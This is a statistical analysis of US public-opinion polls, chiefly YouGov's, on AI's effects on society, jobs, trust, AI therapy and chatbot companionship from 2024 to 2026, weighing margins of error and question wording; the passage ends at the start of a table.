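# Rising AI skepticism in YouGov's US polls, April to September 2025

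## How YouGov polled Americans about AI, and how far pessimism grew

YouGov, an online polling firm, has periodically asked American adults about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2023. Its questions cover AI's effects on society and jobs, what people would let a chatbot do for them, and how far government should regulate AI. During the polls of spring and summer 2025, Congress was weighing a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out in July. YouGov reported growing pessimism over the same months. In December 2024, Americans were almost evenly divided over whether AI's effects on society would be good or bad. By late June 2025, 47% expected bad effects and 26% expected good ones.

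Pessimism grew between those two dates by more than chance can explain. But it was unusually low in December 2024, and surveys from March 2024 had similar results to those from summer 2025. The change is clearest among adults under 30.

### How the polls work

YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys for pay. For each wave (one round of a poll that repeats earlier questions with a fresh sample), it picks about 1,100 adult citizens who together resemble the population, and they answer online. It then weights the answers, counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches target figures for gender, age, race, education, past vote, party and voter registration. These corrections can be large. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov's topline (the published exact questions and overall percentages) for August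 8–11, the weights range from 0.052 to 6.269, so one respondent counted as about a twentieth of a person and another as more than six people.

Weighting makes a poll less precise because uneven weights make the sample behave like a smaller one. A simple random sample of 1,122 people, the size of the August wave, would have a margin of error of about 2.9 points either way, which is how far sampling chance alone could move a result. The usual correction for weighting multiplies that margin by √(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the weights. In August s was 0.891, so the margin becomes 2.9 × 1.34 ≈ 3.9 points, the figure YouGov reports. The other 2025 waves have margins of 3.9 or 4 points.

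That margin reflects only random sampling error, not differences between people who join a panel and people who don't. People who take web surveys for money are presumably more comfortable online than the average American, and YouGov does not weight by use of technology. This matters more for AI than for most subjects because frequent AI users view it much more favorably than other people do.

The margin of error also doesn't account for question wording. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a poll conducted March 14–18, 2024, YouGov asked the same respondents two questions about AI's effects on society. When asked to describe the overall effects, 36% gave a negative answer, compared with 42% when asked what the effects *will be*.

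The margin of error also does not cover the effects of question order. YouGov puts its AI questions inside longer questionnaires, and it left 63 other questions out of the August topline, so readers cannot know what respondents had just been asked. If such errors stay about the same from wave to wave, they distort the trend less than the results of any single poll.

### The readings from December 2024 to August 2025

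YouGov's main question is whether "the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society will be" very positive, somewhat positive, neither, somewhat negative or very negative; respondents can also answer "not sure." The negative share is the percentage who choose somewhat or very negative. A companion question has the same answers but is about the respondent's own life. The December baseline comes from YouGov's report on that poll. The March figures come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov's topline for March 5–7, and the April figures come from YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025).

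| Wave | Sample | Society: negative | Society: positive | Own life: negative | Own life: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 27–Dec 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 34% | 35% | 22% | 33% |
| Mar 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 | 40% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Apr 23–25, 2025 | 1,100 | 41% | 36% | 26% | 36% |
| Jun 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 47% | 26% | – | – |
| Aug 8–11, 2025 | 1,122 | 45% | 32% | 31% | 34% |

In July, YouGov (2025) said the negative share had "steadily increased" from December to June. June was the most pessimistic point of the series. In August, the negative share fell by 2 points and the positive share recovered by 6. The next known wave with this question dates from January 2026, so the series has no reading for September 2025.

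The margin of error is larger for a change between two waves than for a single wave, because chance can push one result down and the other up. For two separate samples, each with a margin of 4 points, the margin for the change is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points when the shares are near 50%. Smaller shares vary a little less, so the margin for a move from 34% to 45% is 5.5 points.

By this test, the 11-point rise from December to August is well beyond chance, and the 7-point rise from March to June passes narrowly. Chance could easily produce the 4-point rise in the negative share from April to August, so those two waves on their own do not establish that pessimism grew. The 6-point rises from December to March and from April to June are too close to call, because YouGov publishes whole percentages and a reported difference of 6 points could be anywhere between 5 and 7. Five waves also make ten possible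 pairs, and chance is likely to have helped widen the largest gap among them.

The positive share moved differently. It jumped about, from 36% in April to 26% in June and 32% in August, but over the whole stretch from December to August it fell by only 3 points, well within the margin. What shrank was the middle. In December about 31% of respondents answered "neither" or "not sure"; in August 22% did. So the growth in pessimism came mostly at the expense of neutral and undecided answers, and much less at the expense of optimism. (This is true of the totals. Each wave has its own respondents, and nobody can tell from the totals which individuals changed their minds.)

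The starting point is a bigger problem for the claim that pessimism rose steadily. YouGov had put the same question to three separate samples within eight days in March 2024. The negative share was 42% in the poll of March 14–18, 47% in YouGov's *AI and Employment* (2024), from March 15–18, and 44% in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), from March 18–21. Public opinion can hardly have changed much in that time, yet the readings differ by up to 5 points, more than the entire rise from April to August 2025. Their average is 44%, practically the same as the 45% of August 2025. Measured from March 2024, pessimism fell by about 10 points and then returned to roughly its earlier level.

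It is unclear why the December figure was so low. Respondents in that poll were also less likely to call AI's effects on society so far negative (28%, compared with 36% in the mid-March poll). This suggests an unusual sample or a real improvement in public mood rather than a quirk of one question. Either way, a chart that begins in December 2024 makes the change look more recent and larger than one that begins nine months earlier.

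Americans were consistently less worried about themselves than about the country. In August, 45% expected AI to harm society, but only 31% expected it to harm their own lives, and slightly more (34%) expected a personal benefit. Personal pessimism also grew, from 22% in December to 31% in August, a statistically significant increase. The 5-point rise from April to August was just short of significant. December was a low point on this question too, as the figure had been between 28% and 33% in the three polls of March 2024.

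### Extinction, deepfakes and dependence

YouGov also asked how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 39% in March 2024, 36% in December 2024, 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025 (16% very concerned, 27% somewhat). The 6-point rise between March and June 2025 is right at the edge of the margin of error, and the June figure is only 4 points above the one from March 2024.

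Other worries rose between the same two waves. The share who were very concerned about misleading deepfakes (realistic video or audio that AI has fabricated) went from 58% to 63%. Strong concern about human dependence on technology went from 45% to 50%, and about a loss of human creativity and drive from 44% to 49%. Distrust of AI's accuracy and worry about lost social contact also rose. None of the three 5-point rises passes the test by itself, and they aren't independent evidence of a trend because they come from the same two sets of people. If the June sample happened to contain a few too many worried people, every item would have gone up together.

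In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the topline for an August 14–16 poll, only 16% of 1,128 respondents put "robots / artificial intelligence" among the most likely causes of human extinction, which seems at first to contradict the 43%. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid or meteor (22%).

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In June respondents considered one danger by itself and could express mild concern without giving up another choice. In August they could choose at most three of eleven named causes, so a person who was somewhat concerned about AI but more afraid of nuclear war, climate change and pandemics had no choice left for it. The party figures fit this explanation. Democrats chose climate change more often than Republicans did (56% to 12%) and AI less often (12% to 18%).

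Fewer people agree with a firmer claim than express a general worry. In YouGov (2026), 22% agreed and 50% disagreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, a statement adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### Party, age and use

The overall figures combine groups whose views changed in different ways. The table shows the negative share by party and age in three 2025 waves and the January 2026 wave, which YouGov published as *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026).

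| Group | Mar 2025 | Apr 2025 | Aug 2025 | Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 41% | 43% | 43% | 48% |
| Independents | 42% | 47% | 47% | 54% |
| Republicans | 39% | 33% | 45% | 45% |
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 34% | 44% | 56% |
| Ages 30–44 | 31% | 41% | 37% | 45% |
| Ages 45–64 | 47% | 45% | 50% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 54% | 43% | 48% | 50% |

Most of these groups contain between 200 and 450 people. The margin of error for a group of 300 is about 7.5 points, so a change between two waves deserves little attention unless it reaches roughly 10 points.

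The parties barely differed in August 2025. Between April and August, the negative share stayed level among Democrats and independents but rose 12 points among Republicans, who account for all of the small overall increase. April looks like an outlier, however. The share of Republicans expecting positive effects was 32% in March, 46% in April and 34% in August. An unusually hopeful sample of Republicans in April would produce this pattern, so the rise is weak evidence for a political explanation such as the fight in Congress.

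The change in pessimism differed by age. Among adults under 30, the share expecting harm from AI rose 18 points, from 26% in March to 44% in August, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and it was higher again in January. Among people aged 65 and over, the share did not grow over the same period. The oldest group had been twice as likely as the youngest to expect harm in March, but the gap had narrowed to 4 points by August. In January the youngest were the most pessimistic of the four age groups.

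The widest division is between people who use AI often and people who do not. YouGov (2025) reported that in March, 56% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, and 17% expected a negative one. Among everyone else, 19% expected a positive effect and 50% a negative one. These figures do not show whether using AI leads people to approve of it or approval leads them to use it, and both are plausible. Pessimism also grew among weekly users, 27% of whom expected a negative effect by June. The overall total implies that the share among everyone else was then about 56%.

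### The same trend in other polls

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, has asked a similar question since 2021 and found no rise in 2025. YouGov relies on volunteers, whereas Pew Research Center (2025) recruits by random sampling of home addresses, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection, and it interviewed 5,023 people in June 2025. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of Americans "more concerned than excited" about the increased use of AI in daily life was 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. On this measure, concern rose between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since.

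The timing of the surveys explains much of the disagreement between Pew and YouGov. According to the topline from Pew Research Center (2026), Pew ran its surveys in August 2024, June 2025 and June 2026, so it took no reading near YouGov's low of December 2024. If YouGov had also skipped that month, its series would run from an average of 44% in March 2024 to 47% in June 2025, which nobody would have called a steady increase.

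Wording may account for some of the remaining difference between Pew's and YouGov's results. Pew asks how people feel about AI, while YouGov asks what they expect from it. Pew also offers the answer "equally concerned and excited", which 38% chose in 2025. People who choose it can grow more worried for some time without changing their answer.

Pew's results match YouGov's much more closely by age group than in the national totals. Among adults under 30, McClain and Park report that the concerned share rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56% to 47%, which helped keep the national figure flat. Both pollsters found that young adults' views of AI had worsened, despite using different panels and questions, so this conclusion is safer than any drawn from the national totals.

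Fox News (2025) polled 1,003 registered voters on June 13–16, 2025, two weeks before YouGov's most pessimistic wave, and found that views of AI had improved since April 2023. The share who considered AI a good thing for society rose 5 points to 43%, while the share who considered it bad rose from 46% to 47%. Fox drew its sample at random from a national voter file and reached most people by telephone.

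The Fox polls are more than two years apart with none in between, so they can't show whether pessimism rose during the first half of 2025. The combined share of voters who called AI good or bad grew from 84% to 90%. YouGov's middle group also shrank, but in the Fox polls most of the newly decided went to the favorable side. Among voters' unprompted first reactions to AI, negative and positive ones each rose by 8 points.

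The share of Americans who gave a negative answer about AI's overall effects on society barely changed between June 2023 (35%) and March 2024 (36%). YouGov (2024) reported a rise from 35% to 42% over that period, but the 42% came from a differently worded question.

### The readings of 2026

In January 2026, 49% of 1,133 respondents expected AI to have negative effects on society and 26% expected positive ones. YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll of 1,099 people from March 31 to April 2, found 46% and 31%. Both polls used the original answer options. The share expecting negative effects was between 45% and 49% in these two polls and those of June and August 2025, and the differences could be due to chance. It did not return to its December low or resume its climb.

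In a poll in between, conducted with *The Economist* on March 6–9, 2026, YouGov changed the answer options. Respondents could say that the effects would be entirely or mostly positive, entirely or mostly negative, or equally positive and negative. Only 16% expected positive effects, half the share of the previous August, while 47% expected negative effects and 27% chose the equal option. Three weeks later, with the old options, the negative share was almost the same, but the positive share was 31%. It seems that people with mixed views tend to choose "somewhat positive" when there is no option for mixed views.

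A 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, which also offered an equal option, found a similar split on AI's impact on the country over the next ten years: 18% positive, 42% negative and 32% equal. The tense of the question again made a difference in 2026. When YouGov (2026) asked in February about AI's effects on society so far, 43% called them negative and 29% positive.

Americans remained about evenly divided on how AI would affect their own lives. In the poll of March 31 to April 2, 31% expected a positive effect and 28% a negative one. At the end of May, YouGov found 37% and 35%.

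## Why Americans expected AI to cut jobs but worried less about their own

Americans were more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs nationally than about its effect on their own. In April 2025, YouGov found that 53% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, while 11% expected it to increase them. Among workers, 40% expected fewer jobs in their own industry, and 34% were concerned about losing their own work or pay. A year later, the share of adults expecting fewer jobs nationally had risen to 64%, but workers' views of their own industries and jobs had hardly changed.

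YouGov asked all adults whether advances in AI would raise or lower "the total number of jobs available in the United States". It asked only employed people, about half of a typical sample, the same question about jobs in "the industry that you are currently employed in", and how concerned they were about AI leading to "losing your job, or having your hours or salary cut". The earlier figures in the table come from YouGov's *AI and Jobs* (2023), YouGov's *AI and Jobs* (2024) and an article on the August 2024 poll, YouGov (2024).

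| Wave | All adults: fewer US jobs | Workers: fewer jobs in own industry | Workers: concerned about own job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | – | 29% | – |
| Jul 2023 | – | 41% | 35% |
| Mar 2024 | – | 43% | 35% |
| Aug 2024 | – | 48% | 34% |
| Apr 2025 | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Jun 2025 | – | 31% | 35% |
| Mar 31–Apr 2, 2026 | 64% | 41% | 36% |

### Jobs in the country

In its poll of August 14–16, 2025, YouGov asked about US jobs differently, having respondents choose the statement closest to their view. Most (62%) said AI would destroy more jobs than it creates, 7% said the reverse, and 13% expected the two to be about equal.

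The rise from 53% in April to 62% in August is larger than chance would explain, but the change in wording could have produced it. The April question mentioned only a total, while the August statement referred to jobs "lost to automation", which suggests a cause of job loss to people who may not have had one in mind. The August statement also came directly after questions about respondents' worries over their own jobs and careers. Neutral and undecided answers fell from 37% to 30% between the two polls, as one would expect if the fuller wording helped unsure people decide. Neither poll's topline results include both versions, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from a real change in opinion.

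YouGov repeated the April 2025 question word for word in its poll of March 31 to April 2, 2026. The share expecting fewer jobs was 11 points higher, about twice the margin of error for a change between the two polls, so pessimism about American jobs grew over that year. How much of that growth had happened by August 2025 is unknown.

The August poll also asked about AI's impact so far on 17 areas of life. Job security was rated worst, with 58% seeing a negative impact and 12% a positive one. Yet more people thought AI had made day-to-day work easier and more convenient (38%) than thought the opposite (23%).

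In the same week, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71% of Americans were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports a sample of 4,446 adults from a randomly recruited panel and a margin of error of 1.5 points. But people can be concerned about permanent job losses without expecting them to happen.

People who expected job losses did not necessarily expect AI to make workers more productive. In June 2025, YouGov found that 27% of Americans expected AI to raise the average productivity of American workers and 32% expected AI to lower it. In the 2026 poll, 64% expected fewer jobs but only 32% expected higher productivity, so at least half of those expecting job losses did not expect productivity to rise. They may have been thinking of machines that replace workers rather than help them, or they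 may have distrusted AI in general.

### Jobs in the respondent's industry

Americans became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but workers seemed to worry less about their own industries. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 40% in April 2025 and 31% in June.

These figures are less precise than those for all adults because they come from subgroups. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so half the sample has a margin about 1.4 times as large, roughly 5.5 points instead of 3.9. In August 2024, only 434 of 1,098 respondents answered the industry question, and the margin was about 6.2 points.

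The 8-point fall from August to April is just within the margin of error for a change between those two polls, about 8.3 points. The 9-point fall from April to June exceeds its margin of about 7.5 points. The full 17-point fall is about twice what chance alone could be expected to produce, but measuring from the highest reading in the series to the lowest since March 2023 exaggerates the trend.

By spring 2026 the share was back at 41%, significantly higher than in June 2025 and almost the same as in July 2023. Four of the last six readings are between 40% and 43%. The simplest explanation is that workers' expectations were fairly stable and June 2025 was an outlier. If so, the June sample was strange, since it was also YouGov's most pessimistic of 2025 on AI and society.

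A difference in the questionnaire could also have contributed. The article on the June poll paraphrases the industry question and does not show what came before it. In July 2023 and August 2024, YouGov first asked how good the US job market was, whereas in April 2025 it asked about total US jobs right before the industry question. The order seems to have mattered little, because the July 2023 and April 2025 results are only a point apart.

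Workers may have become more confident about the job market. In August 2024, YouGov found that 58% of workers who called the job market bad expected AI to shrink their industry, compared with 32% of workers who called it good. But greater confidence can't explain all of the 17-point fall in the share of workers expecting their industry to shrink. About 41% of all adults called the market bad in August 2024. If the same share of workers did, and all of those workers had switched to "good" by June and answered like those who already called it good, the fall would have been 0.41 × 26 ≈ 11 points.

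The usage figures give little support to another possible explanation, that workers used AI on the job and found it less threatening than they had feared. The share of workers who used AI at work at least weekly was about 27% in August 2024 and 26% in April 2025. Workers also did not become more optimistic between those two waves. The share expecting their industry to gain jobs went from 11% to 9%, and the share expecting no effect went from 28% to 30%. The share answering "not sure" rose from 13% to 21%, so the first half of the decline was a move from pessimism to uncertainty.

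### The respondent's own job

Workers' concern about their own jobs was the steadiest of the three measures. Between July 2023 and June 2025, 34% or 35% of workers were very or somewhat concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI. The margin of error for a change is about 7 or 8 points, so the polls could have missed a small rise or fall.

The share of workers who were "not at all concerned" fell to 26% in April 2025, from 33% in July 2023 and 35% in August 2024. Both drops are larger than chance would explain, and the share was still only 27% in 2026. Some workers had evidently become less confident, but not worried enough to show up in the headline figure.

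In August 2025, only 22% of workers were very or fairly worried about AI's impact on their current job. This figure is not comparable with the 35% who were concerned in June, because the August question was new. It asked about worry rather than concern, and its middle option, "fairly worried", is stronger than "somewhat concerned". In the same poll, 35% of people who were not retired, including students and unemployed people, were worried about their future career. The 13-point gap is partly due to the difference between the groups asked. Part of it may also arise because people who think their job is safe now can still doubt that it will be safe in ten years.

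Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (2025) reports that in October 2024, 32% of workers expected AI in the workplace to mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run, while 6% expected more. The 32% figure is close to YouGov's figure for future careers and well above its figure for current jobs.

In April 2025, only 2% of US adults said they had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, the same share as in July 2023 and August 2024, and 75% said this had happened neither to them nor to anyone they knew. The share reporting their own losses was again 2% in spring 2026. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) put the share of workers who had lost a job to AI at about 3%.

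### Why the two expectations can both be reasonable

Quinnipiac University found an even wider gap than YouGov did in the same month. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Quinnipiac's telephone poll of 1,562 randomly dialed adults from April 3–7, found that 56% expected AI to reduce job opportunities for people. Of the 867 employed respondents, 21% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at the university, called this the "Workforce Paradox".

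People can consistently expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still expect to keep their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and nine out of ten workers would also be right to expect to keep theirs. None of these questions asked how many jobs would be lost or how likely respondents were to lose their own, so the answers can't show that workers underestimate their risk, though many may.

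Wording is probably also one reason why YouGov found 34% concerned and Quinnipiac 21%. Quinnipiac asked about jobs becoming obsolete, while YouGov's question also covered cuts in hours or salary.

Among employed respondents to Quinnipiac's poll, 58% of white-collar and 64% of blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities, at least as high a share as among all adults. Retired people, who have no job to worry about, therefore can't be the main reason for the high national figure. Workers themselves were much more pessimistic about the labor market than about their own jobs.

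Comparing answers about the country with answers about workers' own industries is more revealing, because YouGov offered the same options for both questions. In April 2025, 21% were unsure on each question, but 30% of workers expected AI to have no effect on the number of jobs in their own industry, compared with 16% of adults who expected no effect on the number nationally. Many people apparently thought of AI as a threat to other industries. They could be right if the losses are concentrated in a few large industries. They might also know the obstacles to automating their own work but overlook those elsewhere. Or they might base their view of the country on the news and their view of their own job on experience, since three quarters of Americans personally knew of no job lost to AI. The polls don't test any of these explanations.

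### Whether personal worry caught up in 2026

Quinnipiac University repeated its questions in March 2026. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 70% of adults expected fewer job opportunities, up 14 points, and that 30% of 800 employed respondents feared for their own jobs, up 9 points. Both increases are larger than sampling error. Personal worry grew faster in relative terms, by more than two fifths, but the gap between the two figures widened from 35 points to 40.

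In YouGov's polls, the gap between the share of Americans who expected AI to cut jobs nationally and the share worried about their own job grew from 19 points to 28, because worry about one's own job rose by only 2 points. Quinnipiac found a larger rise in that worry, but the two results overlap within their margins of error. YouGov's is compatible with a true rise of up to about 9 points, and Quinnipiac's with one as small as 4. Worry about one's own job probably rose somewhat after April 2025, but less than pessimism about jobs nationally.

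In Quinnipiac's polls, concern about one's own job rose from 25% to 32% among white-collar workers but only from 20% to 22% among blue-collar workers, although both groups were about equally pessimistic about jobs in general. These subgroups are small, and either rise could be due to chance.

In May 2026, YouGov found 51% of Americans very or somewhat worried about AI replacing jobs that they and their families depend on. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, reported by Konduparty (2026), found 53% worried that AI could put them or another member of their household out of work, and 37% not concerned. Both questions cover more than one person's job, so the results don't show that personal worry had risen from a third to a half. If each of two jobs in a household independently had a one-in-three chance of worrying the respondent, about 56% of respondents (1 − (2/3)²) would be worried about at least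 one of them.

Young adults also became more pessimistic about jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of adults under 30 expecting fewer US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026. This was level with people aged 30 to 64 and higher than the 63% among people aged 65 and over. Quinnipiac found that Generation Z, born from 1997 on, was the most pessimistic generation, with 81% expecting fewer opportunities. By contrast, in YouGov's May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults for CBS News (2026), most people of all ages expected fewer jobs, but younger people were somewhat less likely to do so.

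Polls differed on whether young people also feared more for themselves, depending on who answered. Among employed people, 26% of Generation Z told Quinnipiac they were concerned about their own job becoming obsolete, compared with 34% of Millennials. In YouGov's May poll, which included people without jobs, 60% of adults under 30 were worried about work that they or their families rely on, compared with 51% of all adults. Questions limited to employed people leave out students and young people looking for a first job, who may be among the most worried.

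## What Americans thought of chatbots, AI therapists and AI companions

By spring 2025 about half of Americans had used AI to look something up, but most ruled out talking to it for company, and about two thirds did not trust it to make ethical decisions. Most of these views changed little over the following year. The main exception was worry about AI's effect on mental health, which grew considerably after June 2025, especially among adults under 30. This age group was also unusually likely to confide in chatbots.

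### Personal uses

In April 2025, YouGov asked Americans about twenty uses of AI. For each one, respondents could say they had tried it, had not tried it but would consider it, or would not consider it. The table covers four of these uses. It shows the share of each age group that had tried each one and the share of all adults who would not consider it.

| Use | All adults | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ | Would not consider it |
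|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up an answer | 51% | 52% | 59% | 53% | 37% | 19% |
| Health advice | 24% | 32% | 27% | 22% | 15% | 39% |
| Advice on a personal matter | 22% | 35% | 37% | 12% | 7% | 49% |
| Conversation for companionship | 16% | 27% | 32% | 7% | 3% | 59% |

More people ruled out using AI for companionship than for any other use on the list. Writing poetry or lyrics came second, at 52%. Even among adults under 30, 45% would not consider talking to AI for companionship.

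People aged 45 to 64 used AI to look things up about as often as younger adults did, but far fewer had used it for personal advice or company. Among people aged 30 to 44, 32% had used AI for companionship, but this group had only 175 respondents and a margin of error of about 9 points, so the poll doesn't show that they did so more than people under 30. The gap between people under and over 45 is much too large to be due to chance.

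An AP-NORC poll in July found almost the same level of use. Of its 1,437 respondents, 16% had used AI for companionship, including 25% of those under 30, according to the article *So far, only one-third of Americans have ever used AI for work*.

In spring 2026, YouGov found that 30% of respondents had used AI for health advice, a rise slightly larger than chance would explain. The shares who had used it for personal advice (25%) and companionship (14%) were within sampling error of the April 2025 figures.

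### Trust in accuracy and ethics

YouGov also asked how much people trusted AI to do three things. The table gives the share who answered "not much" or "not at all".

| Distrusted AI to | Mar 2025 | Jun 2025 | Mar 31–Apr 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide accurate information | 43% | 50% | 45% |
| Make unbiased decisions | 55% | 57% | 56% |
| Make ethical decisions | 65% | 67% | 64% |

Distrust of AI's accuracy rose by 7 points between March and June. The margin of error for a change between the two polls was about 5.6 points, so YouGov had grounds to report in July that this distrust was growing. Part of the rise may have come from the June sample, which was unusually pessimistic. The 2026 figure is too close to both earlier ones to show whether distrust of accuracy fell back or stayed up. Distrust of AI's ethics rose by 2 points, which could easily be chance.

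Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) draws on polling of more than 10,000 Americans from April to August. Two thirds did not trust AI to be safe, and half did not trust it to be helpful. Inaccurate information was among the main reasons people gave for calling it unsafe.

In June, 48% of Americans had used AI to look something up and 50% distrusted its accuracy. To some extent, these are different people. The two shares add up to 98%, so the groups need not have overlapped. Age partly separates them. In March, YouGov found that 31% of adults under 30 distrusted AI's accuracy, compared with 53% of people aged 65 and over.

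Many AI users also have doubts about it. In a YouGov poll of 1,500 adults on July 14, 2025, 69% of AI users trusted it to some degree, though only 5% trusted it completely, and 59% were concerned about its accuracy. So at least 28% of users (69 + 59 − 100) both trusted AI and worried about its accuracy. Among people who used it three or more times a week, 82% trusted it and 63% were concerned about its accuracy, so at least 45% did both.

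That combination is reasonable, because a source that is usually right can save time even if its answers need checking when something important depends on them. Also, someone who tried AI once out of curiosity counts as having used it.

It is even easier to use AI while distrusting its ethics, because translating a text or finding a recipe requires no moral judgment. The distrust also extends to the future. In the August 8–11 poll, YouGov asked how AI would compare with professionals at 22 tasks a decade from now. AI was rated worst at "making complex ethical decisions", which 58% expected it to do worse than people.

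### AI therapists

In the same August poll, YouGov asked people to imagine they were seeking therapy. Only 21% said they would be comfortable using a smartphone app with an AI therapist instead of visiting someone in person, while 68% would be uncomfortable, including 47% very uncomfortable.

The question replaces both the human therapist with an AI and the in-person visit with an app, and some respondents may dislike therapy by phone even with a human therapist. The question also compares AI only with an in-person visit, which not everyone can get or afford. Someone who would much rather see a human therapist might still use an AI one if they had no other option, so the 68% does not measure how many people would refuse AI therapy.

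Of the ten tasks on which YouGov asked Americans to compare today's AI with professionals, therapy got the worst rating: 58% thought AI was worse and 11% thought it was better. Driving was next, with 54% rating AI worse. When asked about ten years from now, 51% still expected AI to be worse at therapy and 16% expected it to be better. People were more hopeful about medical diagnosis, where the share rating AI worse fell from 43% for today to 32% for a decade from now.

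Another August survey suggests why expectations for therapy were so low. YouGov (2025) asked 1,502 adults about the risks of AI mental health tools. The most common answer was a lack of human understanding or emotional nuance (53%), followed by harmful or inaccurate advice (50%) and privacy (49%). Better technology might reduce the errors, but it would not satisfy people who want a human to understand them.

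In that survey, 11% were open to using AI for mental health, 49% were reluctant, and only 4% had ever done so. The 11% is about half the share who said they would be comfortable with an AI therapist, perhaps because people answering the therapy question had to assume they needed help.

National opinion had hardly changed by spring 2026, when YouGov found 23% comfortable with an AI therapist and 66% uncomfortable. It also found that 55% thought AI was worse than professionals and 50% expected it to be worse in ten years. But among adults under 30, the share who would be comfortable rose from 23% to 37%. The margin of error for a change in groups of this size is about 10 points, so the shift is probably real.

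Despite that comfort, only 6% of Americans said in spring 2026 that they had used AI for therapy, a quarter as many as had asked it for personal advice. The two can be similar, and some people who discuss a divorce or a bad week with a chatbot presumably don't call it therapy.

### Social contact, dating and mental health

In March 2025, 41% of Americans were very concerned about AI reducing face-to-face contact, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. The share who were very concerned rose to 46% in June, but the increase was slightly smaller than the margin of error for a change between polls.

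YouGov's poll of August 14–16 found that 40% of Americans thought AI's impact on dating and romance had been negative so far, while 13% thought it had been positive. A quarter saw no real impact and 21% didn't know. The question didn't specify a kind of AI, so respondents could have been thinking of fake profiles, messages written by chatbots or artificial partners.

Chatbot users reported less harm to their own social lives. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults from October 23 to 27, and 58% had used a chatbot. Of those users, 55% felt that chatbots had not changed how social they were, 25% felt less social and 6% felt more social. Among the same users, 85% found chatbots helpful and 3% felt addicted. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that few Americans thought chatbots affected their happiness or relationships.

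Unlike most of the 2025 trends, worry about AI's effect on mental health changed little at first and rose later. The share who were very concerned about AI making mental health problems worse was 33% in March 2025, 35% in June and 43% by spring 2026. The 8-point increase since June is well beyond the margin of error. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 29% to 45%, and among people aged 45 to 64, it rose from 37% to 50%.

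Young adults thus became both more worried about AI's effect on mental health and more comfortable with an AI therapist. These may be different people, and the published results don't show how far the two groups overlap. Someone could also hold both views, thinking that a chatbot built for therapy would help while general chatbots do harm.

### Friendship and romance with chatbots

On October 16, 2025, YouGov asked Americans in two surveys about relationships with AI companions, meaning chatbots used for friendship, emotional support or romance. In *Do you think you could ever form a deep emotional bond* (2025), a survey of 5,484 adults, 1% said they already had such a bond with a chatbot, 11% thought they definitely or probably could form one, and 61% said they definitely could not. Fewer were open to romance. In *Do you think you could ever have a romantic relationship* (2025), 1% said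 they already had one with a chatbot, 5% thought they could, and 81% said they definitely could not.

A week or so later, Yahoo/YouGov asked the same two questions and got about half as many favorable answers: 6% said they had or could form a deep bond, and 3% said they had or could have a romance. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much that quickly, and the difference on emotional bonds is far larger than sampling error. Just before these questions, Yahoo/YouGov had asked chatbot users whether they were addicted and whether chatbots made them dumber or less social, which may have made the idea of a bond less appealing.

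By spring 2026, 10% of Americans thought they could form a deep bond with an AI and 1% said they already had, nearly the same shares as on October 16. Adults under 45 were about three times as likely as older adults to think they could (16% vs. 5%).

In late June 2026, YouGov found that 10% of Americans, and 18% of those under 30, said they had an ongoing personal friendship with a chatbot. It seems that many people will call a chatbot a friend without claiming a deep emotional bond. In the same poll, 13% of Americans, and 23% of those under 30, said they had told a chatbot a problem or secret that they had told nobody else. Among parents, 69% said they would definitely not let AI be their child's main friend or companion.

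### Why counts of companion users differ so much

Some surveys have found that AI companions are rare and others that they are common, largely because the surveys count different things. YouGov's figures above depend on respondents recognizing that they use AI for a particular purpose or have a particular kind of relationship with it.

Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) used a much broader definition. The survey, which YouGov conducted for the university in May 2026, counted people as "AI companion users" if they had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes. These included personal advice and amusement as well as romantic chat and company when lonely.

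Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, counted AI companion use by type of product. Its *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) describes a survey of 13- to 17-year-olds. The survey covered chatbots designed for personal conversation and excluded assistants that merely answer questions (Perez, 2025, *72% of U.S. teens have used AI companions, study finds*). Teenagers who had tried such a chatbot even once counted as users.

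| Survey | Who counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
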